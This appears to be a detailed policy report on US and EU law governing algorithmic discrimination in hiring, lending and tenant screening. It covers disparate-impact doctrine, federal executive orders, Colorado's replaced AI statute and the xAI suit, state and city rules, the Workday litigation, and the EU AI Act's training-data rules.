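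1. Nearly every hiring practice has an unequal effect on some group.
2. An employer that could be liable for the effect will watch the numbers and change its decisions to improve them.
3. A decision that changes for this reason is a decision based on race, even if the new practice never mentions race.
4. The government may not pressure private employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise.
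5. Title VII must therefore mean something narrower than liability for effects alone.

The narrower meaning comes from Justice Antonin Scalia, who suggested in a separate opinion in the New Haven firefighters' case that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for detecting intentional discrimination. On this view, a large gap between groups with no sensible explanation suggests that someone intended it, and the employer is liable because of that likely intent.

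The Office of Legal Counsel's best recent precedent is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that law to ban certain discriminatory results, and courts had long read the ban broadly. The Court held that the ban applies only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office proposes to read Title VII the same way.

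*Griggs* is harder to fit into this account, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting a finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose. The office responds that the facts, including segregated jobs and the timing of the tests, carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination. This is a fair point about the company, but the Court gave a different reason for its ruling. The office also lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related requirements, although the Court struck down both in *Griggs*.

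The argument also depends on how employers behave. The office supports its claim about quotas with court opinions, legal scholarship and the New Haven case, but gives no figures for how often employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit by making decisions based on race. Employers have other options, such as dropping a requirement that doesn't predict job performance or gathering evidence that one does. The office replies that gathering this evidence is too burdensome. For an employer that validates a test by showing that scores correlate with job performance, the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. The office cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls these requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer. This burden is a good reason to simplify the guidelines, but a weaker reason to presume that the tests work.

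### What would change for a résumé screener

In the earlier example, a retailer's screener trained on past hiring decisions passed 40% of men and 24% of women. The Office of Legal Counsel would change each step of a case brought by a woman it rejected.

She would first have to identify the practice and show that it caused the gap. Title VII already requires this, but the office would require her first court filing to include facts that make the causal link plausible. At that point an applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. The retailer or its software vendor holds the training data, the inputs and the other applicants' results.

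The retailer would then have to show a plausible connection to the job, with a presumption in its favour. It could say that its recruiters know what makes a good manager and that the model finds people like those they hired. That explanation is rational, even though the retailer could give it just as well for a model trained on biased decisions. The woman could still win if she found something with no plausible link to the work, such as Amazon's penalty for the word "women's", but she would need access to the model to find it.

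Finally, she would need an alternative that serves the retailer "just as well", including on cost. Suppose the retailer's current model is 85.0% accurate with an impact ratio of 0.60, and another is 84.8% accurate with a ratio of 0.85. Under the office's standard, the retailer can refuse the second model because it is slightly less accurate. If the two were equally accurate on past data but experts disagreed about how well they would work for next year's applicants, she would probably still lose, because the office says that an alternative of debatable effectiveness is not enough. A developer may find many nearly equal models but can rarely prove beyond debate that they are equally effective.

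The office says that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, but also that refusing an equally good alternative with less racial impact can be evidence of discrimination. An employer that switches models because the new one has a smaller racial gap therefore seems to do what the office condemns, while an employer that refuses to switch risks liability. The opinion does not explain how to avoid both problems.

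Despite its leniency, the office does not accept diversity as a business need, so an employer cannot defend a requirement by saying that it makes the staff more diverse. The office also reads disparate-impact law as protecting majority groups, so white or male applicants could challenge such a requirement based on its effects.

The office limits its conclusions to Title VII, so older applicants lose no protection directly. It also says that age, unlike race, is not a category that makes courts suspicious of a law. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, has claims against Workday based on both age and race. The same screening tool may therefore be held to a much weaker federal standard for its effect on black people or women than for its effect on older people.

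### The replies

Critics can reply that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and did not include intent in the list of what a plaintiff must prove. In the same act, Congress allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. That exclusion would make little sense if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent.

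The office says it is interpreting the 1991 text to save it from being unconstitutional. This approach, called constitutional avoidance, works only if the text can fairly be read that way, and parts of the office's reading look strained. For example, its rule that an alternative must match the original on cost relies on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 ruling, although the 1991 act requires courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that ruling. In the office's partial defense, four justices had used the same wording in 1988.

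Courts can reject all of this, and *Griggs* binds lower courts until the Supreme Court overrules it. But *Callais* makes the argument based on Congress's actions less secure, because Congress had also amended the Voting Rights Act and the Supreme Court still narrowed it, with three justices dissenting.

Algorithms raise a separate objection to the office's approach. A test for hidden intent suits a manager who uses a pretext to exclude people, but a model can produce the same gap without anyone wanting it. The gap is then little evidence of motive, so the reason for counting it no longer applies. Under this approach, the more an employer delegates its decisions to software, the less intent there may be to infer.

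Supporters of the opinion can accept this. They may say that there was no discrimination for the law to punish if nobody intended the outcome and the practice is rational. The disagreement is over whether civil-rights law should protect applicants only from an employer's discriminatory motives, or also from barriers that serve no purpose. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court took the second view. A rationality standard would still remove absurd barriers, but most faulty screeners are not absurd, because they predict something related to the job, though less well than the employer believes.

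### The argument that corrections make AI less truthful

The administration's second argument first appeared in July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of models that fail this standard include one that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. The order covers federal purchases of language models, so it doesn't apply to a retailer's screener or a bank's credit model.

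In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump applied the same argument to state law. He criticised Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that avoiding unequal impacts may force models to give false results. xAI has since challenged the statute in court. Trump also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026, about four months late.

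The argument is right about some corrections. Suppose a lender's records are reliable, and 10% of borrowers in group A and 20% in group B default. If a rule made the lender's model assign every borrower a 15% risk, the average forecast would be five points too high for A and five points too low for B. The lender would overcharge A and lend to some people in B who cannot repay. There is a similar risk in relabelling rejected job applicants as "hired" until the groups' hiring rates match, without evidence that the original decisions were wrong. An image of a historical person can also be plainly false.

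The argument is weaker when the labels themselves are in dispute. In the earlier example, managers had hired only 40% of the qualified applicants from group B. The model that hired none of them matched those records better than a rule that hired every qualified applicant. Someone who measures truthfulness against the records would call the model more truthful and treat the rule as a distortion.

Whether correcting an output makes it more truthful depends on what the output is meant to estimate. Suppose a screener gives a qualified applicant from B a score of 40%. That score is correct if it estimates the chance that the company's managers would have hired the applicant. If it estimates the chance that the applicant is qualified, it is badly wrong, and correcting it makes the output more truthful. In the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, changing the label made the scores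 a better guide to illness and also shrank the racial gap.

The accuracy argument therefore needs evidence that the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker cares about. Loan repayment often is, at least for people who received loans. Hiring decisions generally aren't, and arrests are a doubtful measure of crime. When the records are unreliable, an order to leave the output alone also leaves the records' errors in place.

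Many corrections also don't falsify the model's output. A lender falsifies nothing by picking the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. The same is true of an employer that lowers the cut-off for everyone, because a cut-off is a choice about whom to interview, not a claim about an applicant. Setting separate cut-offs by race may be unlawful because it treats applicants unequally, but it doesn't change their scores.

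The FTC's power over deception fits this dispute poorly. Under the agency's long-standing definition, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An employer that knows its vendor has adjusted a model to reduce disparities has not been misled. It looks closer to a typical deception case when a vendor promises to predict job performance but its model predicts past hiring decisions.

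The order on "woke AI" has some support in the hiring audits by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks, in which many newer language models favoured black or female candidates. If training against prejudice caused these gaps, developers overcorrected, and rejected white or male applicants have reason to complain. But a developer can find such a gap only by comparing results by race or sex, and can fix it only by changing the outputs. The administration's argument against adjusting models to reduce disparities would also apply to that fix.

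An FTC policy statement, even a final one, is guidance and cannot by itself override a state law. The FTC Act does not expressly override state anti-discrimination laws either. To avoid complying with such a law, a company would have to persuade a court that compliance means deceiving customers, and the court would have to decide for itself what a truthful output is.

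## What do states, courts and the European Union require now?

As federal agencies have withdrawn, state law and private lawsuits have become the main legal checks on algorithmic discrimination in the United States. California, Illinois and New Jersey treat unjustified disparities as unlawful even if nobody intended them, while Texas's AI law requires proof of intent. Colorado has replaced a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with a duty to explain decisions. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules on training data, but they don't apply to hiring and credit systems until December 2027.

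### Colorado's first law and the xAI suit

Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on the subject, in 2024. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar services. It would have required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Developers would have had to document how they checked their training data for unsuitable sources and possible biases. Companies using the systems would have had to carry out risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts.

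Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four constitutional claims: that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection. According to the complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), Colorado was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

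The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, using the equal-protection argument it makes against disparate-impact liability generally. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This second objection was stronger, because the exemption treated some decisions based on race more leniently than others. The law's main duty, to take reasonable care against unlawful effects, did not require equal outcomes, and a company could have met it by testing its model and replacing a bad label.

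Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled on either point. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general had agreed to a pause, and that on 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI was to file that request, or an amended complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or legislation (HR Dive, 2026). EPIC expected the replacement to make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's proposed statement on truthful outputs still named the old law in July, after Colorado had repealed it.

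### What Colorado requires from January 2027

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers any automated output that is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people.

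Suppose the retailer's résumé screener, trained on past hiring decisions, rejects a woman in Denver in February 2027. The retailer must already have told applicants that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent notice near the application form. Within 30 days of the decision, it must tell her in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain her rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

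She can then correct factual errors in her data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must look at the primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. This is stricter than merely requiring human involvement. But the retailer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a retailer that rejected 1,360 of 2,000 applicants may say it cannot afford to review every rejection.

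The right to correction does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The woman can therefore fix a wrong employment date but not a low score that results from biased labels. She also would not learn from an explanation of her own rejection that the screener passed 40% of men and 24% of women. Notice and correction help with errors in one person's file, but most mechanisms behind algorithmic discrimination affect a whole group.

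The rules on training data also require little. A vendor must describe, "to the extent known", the categories of data it used to train the system, and must disclose known limitations. It doesn't have to show that the data were representative or that the label was a good one. A careful employer could still learn from a description such as "past applications and hiring decisions" that the model imitates recruiters. A retailer that builds a screener only for its own use doesn't have to provide this description to anyone, because it isn't a developer under the law.

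In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, the law firm Goodwin expects companies to test their systems anyway because of the liability rules. Vendors and users can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and courts must divide fault between them. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. An employer that could once have relied on a vendor's promise to pay therefore has a reason to check the product. The strength of that reason depends on how often rejected applicants sue, and the law gives them no new right to do so.

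The new law removes exemptions for banks, as Goodwin notes, but many industries remain exempt, as EPIC complains. A notice that banks already send under federal credit law can count if it contains what Colorado requires. Insurers that comply with a separate state insurance law are treated as compliant. Most health-care providers and health plans are exempt, and owe patients only a general notice, except when they act as employers or decide who gets financial assistance. A Denver hospital could therefore use a cost-based score, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, without explaining it to anyone.

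Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing an enforcement action, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The unfinished Colorado rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists draft rules on 11 August, followed by public comments and a hearing on 26 October. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October.

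The August draft would make the explanations much more useful. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer would have to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons and disclose any score and the data behind it. It could not tell her only that she failed to meet its internal standards. In one example, an employer rejects someone based on socioeconomic status inferred from job history and location. The employer would have to say so, which would reveal the use of a likely proxy.

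Business groups object to much of this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticises a presumption in the October draft. If a decision-maker reviewed an output about someone and the decision matched it, the state would presume that the output influenced the decision. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which the applicant has no way to get.

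The Chamber's complaint about data sources is stronger. The October draft would require a company to name its sources, including specific data brokers, and would presume that it knows where its vendors and brokers got their information. The statute requires "types, categories, and sources", which may not include tracing every supplier's supplier. The Chamber also wants at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the date the duties apply. The state has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes an earlier commitment in the xAI case not to enforce a replacement law until the rulemaking ends. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

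### Other state and city laws

| Law | In force | Main demand | Can an unintended disparity break it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California employment rules | October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory tools; keep records for four years | Yes, if unjustified | State agency and applicants |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects; tell people about AI use | Yes | State agency and applicants |
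| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | December 2025 | Justify practices that have unequal effects | Yes, if unjustified | State agency and applicants |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | Do not use AI with intent to discriminate | Not by itself | Attorney general |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Publish an annual bias audit; notify candidates | No; any audit result is allowed | City agency |

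California's civil-rights regulator has issued rules under the state's existing employment law for software that makes or assists employment decisions. The rules don't require testing for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer therefore weakens its defence if it never tests, or if it finds a large gap between groups and ignores it. The rules also define an employer's agent to include a company that performs the employer's usual functions, such as screening applicants, so vendors may be liable too.

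A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a system if a recruiter knows how to interpret its score, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. The retailer's recruiters never read the résumés below the cut-off, so the rules would probably cover its rejections.

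Where the privacy rules apply, people must get notice before the system is used and can generally opt out or appeal to a human. But an employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software works without unlawful discrimination. To rely on that exception, an employer would have to know whether the software discriminates, which in practice requires testing it.

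Illinois makes it a civil-rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. That ban covers the best-known proxy but not many others, such as college names and gaps in employment. People can complain to the state's human-rights agency and later go to court, which makes the Illinois law easier for applicants to use than Colorado's new one.

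New Jersey's rules set out a procedure for disparate-impact claims in employment, housing, credit and other areas, and clarify that it covers automated tools. The procedure resembles the three-step test under Title VII and the housing rule that HUD proposes to repeal. Tenants in New Jersey will keep the state procedure even if HUD repeals its rule.

Texas sided with the federal administration on disparate impact. Its AI statute provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate, so a screening tool that learned bias from old hiring records would rarely violate it. But the statute did not repeal older laws, so an applicant in Dallas can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or the state's own employment statute.

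### New York City's experiment with published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on whether mandatory disclosure works. Employers that use covered hiring software must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They must publish a summary and tell candidates about the software at least 10 business days before using it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law allows an employer to keep using software with a published impact ratio of 0.4, though that figure could help someone suing under another law.

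For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a posted audit report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Under city rules, the software's output must outweigh every other factor or override a human conclusion to meet that test. An employer can decide privately that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell whether an employer has no covered software or is ignoring the law.

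The state comptroller, who audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, found a similar problem. The city agency had received only two complaints in two years, and candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Colorado's broader definition partly addresses this problem, because an output counts even if it is one factor among several, but Colorado also lets each company make the first judgement about whether the law applies.

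Published audits may be unrepresentative, because employers with poor results have more to lose by publishing them. Good published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

### The attorneys general's guidance

In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* to remind companies and residents that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful. They accuse the Trump administration of misrepresenting the law and call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool". They recommend data collection, training and public engagement to help organisations check their practices. The signatories include California, Illinois and New York, but not Colorado, New Jersey or Texas.

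The guidance creates no new duties. It is useful mainly as a sign of where public enforcement may continue, since employers in these states could still be investigated even when the EEOC is less active. But the constitutional argument against disparate impact could also apply to state laws, because the Equal Protection Clause binds states directly. If the Supreme Court held that Congress may not make employers liable for unequal effects alone, New Jersey's rules would face the same challenge. The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was an early attempt to apply the argument to a state.

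### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination apply to employers and their agents. Workday's customers, not Workday, decide whom to hire, so Derek Mobley argued that the software company was acting as their agent. He said the customers had delegated to Workday part of a traditional employer's job, which was rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

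In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed this theory to proceed. She distinguished software that participates in the decision from a tool that only carries out an employer's instructions, such as a spreadsheet sorted by a manager's criteria. One of Mobley's allegations was that a rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it recruited workers for employers.

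Workday mainly objects that its customers choose the criteria and keep control. The court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the agency theory will be much weaker if the evidence supports Workday's objection. The theory matters because an applicant who sues one employer may have too few records to show a disparity, while a vendor used by thousands of employers may have millions. It also lets applicants sue the company that can change the model.

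In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. A collective action lets people with similar claims join one lawsuit, but they must opt in, unlike members of most class actions for money. This one covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the group could be very large. Lin did not think its size was a reason to refuse potential members notice. In July 2025 she also included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

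Preliminary certification requires much less evidence than winning the case. Lin found that the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday could later try to break up the group by showing that employers configured the software too differently for one answer to apply to all the applicants. The plaintiffs would need to choose their statistics carefully, since figures pooled from many employers can mislead.

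The age claim has another weakness outside California. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which cover states including Illinois and Florida, have held that the age law's ban on disparate impact protects employees but not applicants. Those rulings don't bind the court in San Francisco, but nationally it remains unsettled whether applicants can bring such claims over hiring software.

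### Two Massachusetts cases that changed the software

SafeRent sells scores that help landlords choose tenants. Mary Louis, a black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would cover much of the rent, and offered references showing about 16 years of on-time payments. The landlord's management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score. She and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history, ignored the value of vouchers and disproportionately harmed black and Hispanic applicants.

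SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a federal judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders unless an independent expert acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score. Landlords can still see the underlying records. The settlement addresses the problem HUD raised in 2024 about judging voucher holders by their credit history.

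In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. One of its models had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. She also alleged that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary discretionary decisions by its staff, failed to test them for disparate impact, and automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

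The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies and a governance system for its models, test the models for fair-lending problems, and report to the attorney general. This is a rare enforcement case that deals directly with training labels. Massachusetts relied partly on its own consumer-protection law, so the CFPB's later withdrawal of the effects test doesn't remove the basis for similar cases.

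Neither settlement sets a precedent, and both companies avoided a ruling on whether they had discriminated. But each company had to change how it built or used a model, which none of the American disclosure laws described above requires.

### The EU's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include software for recruiting and managing workers, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The list does not expressly mention tenant screening by private landlords.

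Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. A recruiter in Portugal could therefore question a model trained only on Swedish applications.

Developers must also record where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assume the data measure. The hospital score's developer would have had to write down that it used cost as a measure of illness, and someone could then have checked that assumption. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. Article 10 covers misleading labels, missing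 groups and feedback loops, three causes of bias that most American rules leave to the developer.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on disparities and no threshold for "sufficiently representative" data, so much will depend on technical standards and regulators. Because representative records can still contain prejudiced decisions, the duty to examine data for bias matters more than the duty to collect a representative sample.

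Checking for bias often requires information that European privacy law restricts, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, limit access to it, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Age and sex are not in these specially protected categories, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

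The permission removes a legal obstacle, but developers may still lack the data, because many European employers have never recorded applicants' race and people may refuse to provide it. The deletion rule also makes later bias harder to detect, since retraining can bring a disparity back after the developer has deleted the information needed to find it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. After a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act, the date for hiring, credit and the other listed uses is now 2 December 2027. Goodwin mentions the agreement as one influence on Colorado's retreat. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

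Until then, European companies are subject to older laws. EU equality directives forbid indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Indirect discrimination is close to disparate impact, and a claimant does not need to prove intent. EU data-protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

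### What one company would have to do

Suppose the retailer uses its self-built screener in Denver, Los Angeles, Chicago, Newark, Dallas, New York and Berlin. It should first record every point in hiring where the score affects applicants, including automatic cut-offs that recruiters never see. Local definitions differ, but the retailer needs this list to decide which laws apply.

The retailer must then tell applicants about the software. If New York's rules cover the screener, the retailer must give this notice at least 10 business days in advance and publish an independent audit. From January 2027, Colorado requires an explanation after each rejection. California's privacy rules require notice before use if the retailer is large enough. The retailer also needs reviewers with the time and authority to reverse decisions. Keeping the relevant records for four years would meet California's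 rule and exceed Colorado's three-year minimum.

Notices will not protect the retailer from a disparate-impact claim in Chicago or Newark. To defend against one, it needs to compare selection rates by group, investigate the label and any likely proxies, and keep evidence that higher scores predict better work. It should also look for alternatives that serve the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. The Texas AI law requires none of this, but Title VII still applies in Dallas, so using a separate, untested model in Texas would save little and add risk.

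The law also limits how employers can reduce a gap. Replacing "hired" with a measure of later performance is defensible in all seven cities, but lowering the cut-off for women would violate Title VII in the six American ones.

In Berlin, unlike in Colorado, the retailer counts as the developer because it built the screener for its own use. If Article 10 applies to the system, the retailer will have to document the training data, examine them for bias and justify its choice of label. Systems already in use before the new start date generally become subject to these duties only after their design changes significantly. A retailer could therefore avoid Article 10 for some time by leaving an old screener unchanged, but rebuilding the screener to fix a biased label might make Article 10 apply.
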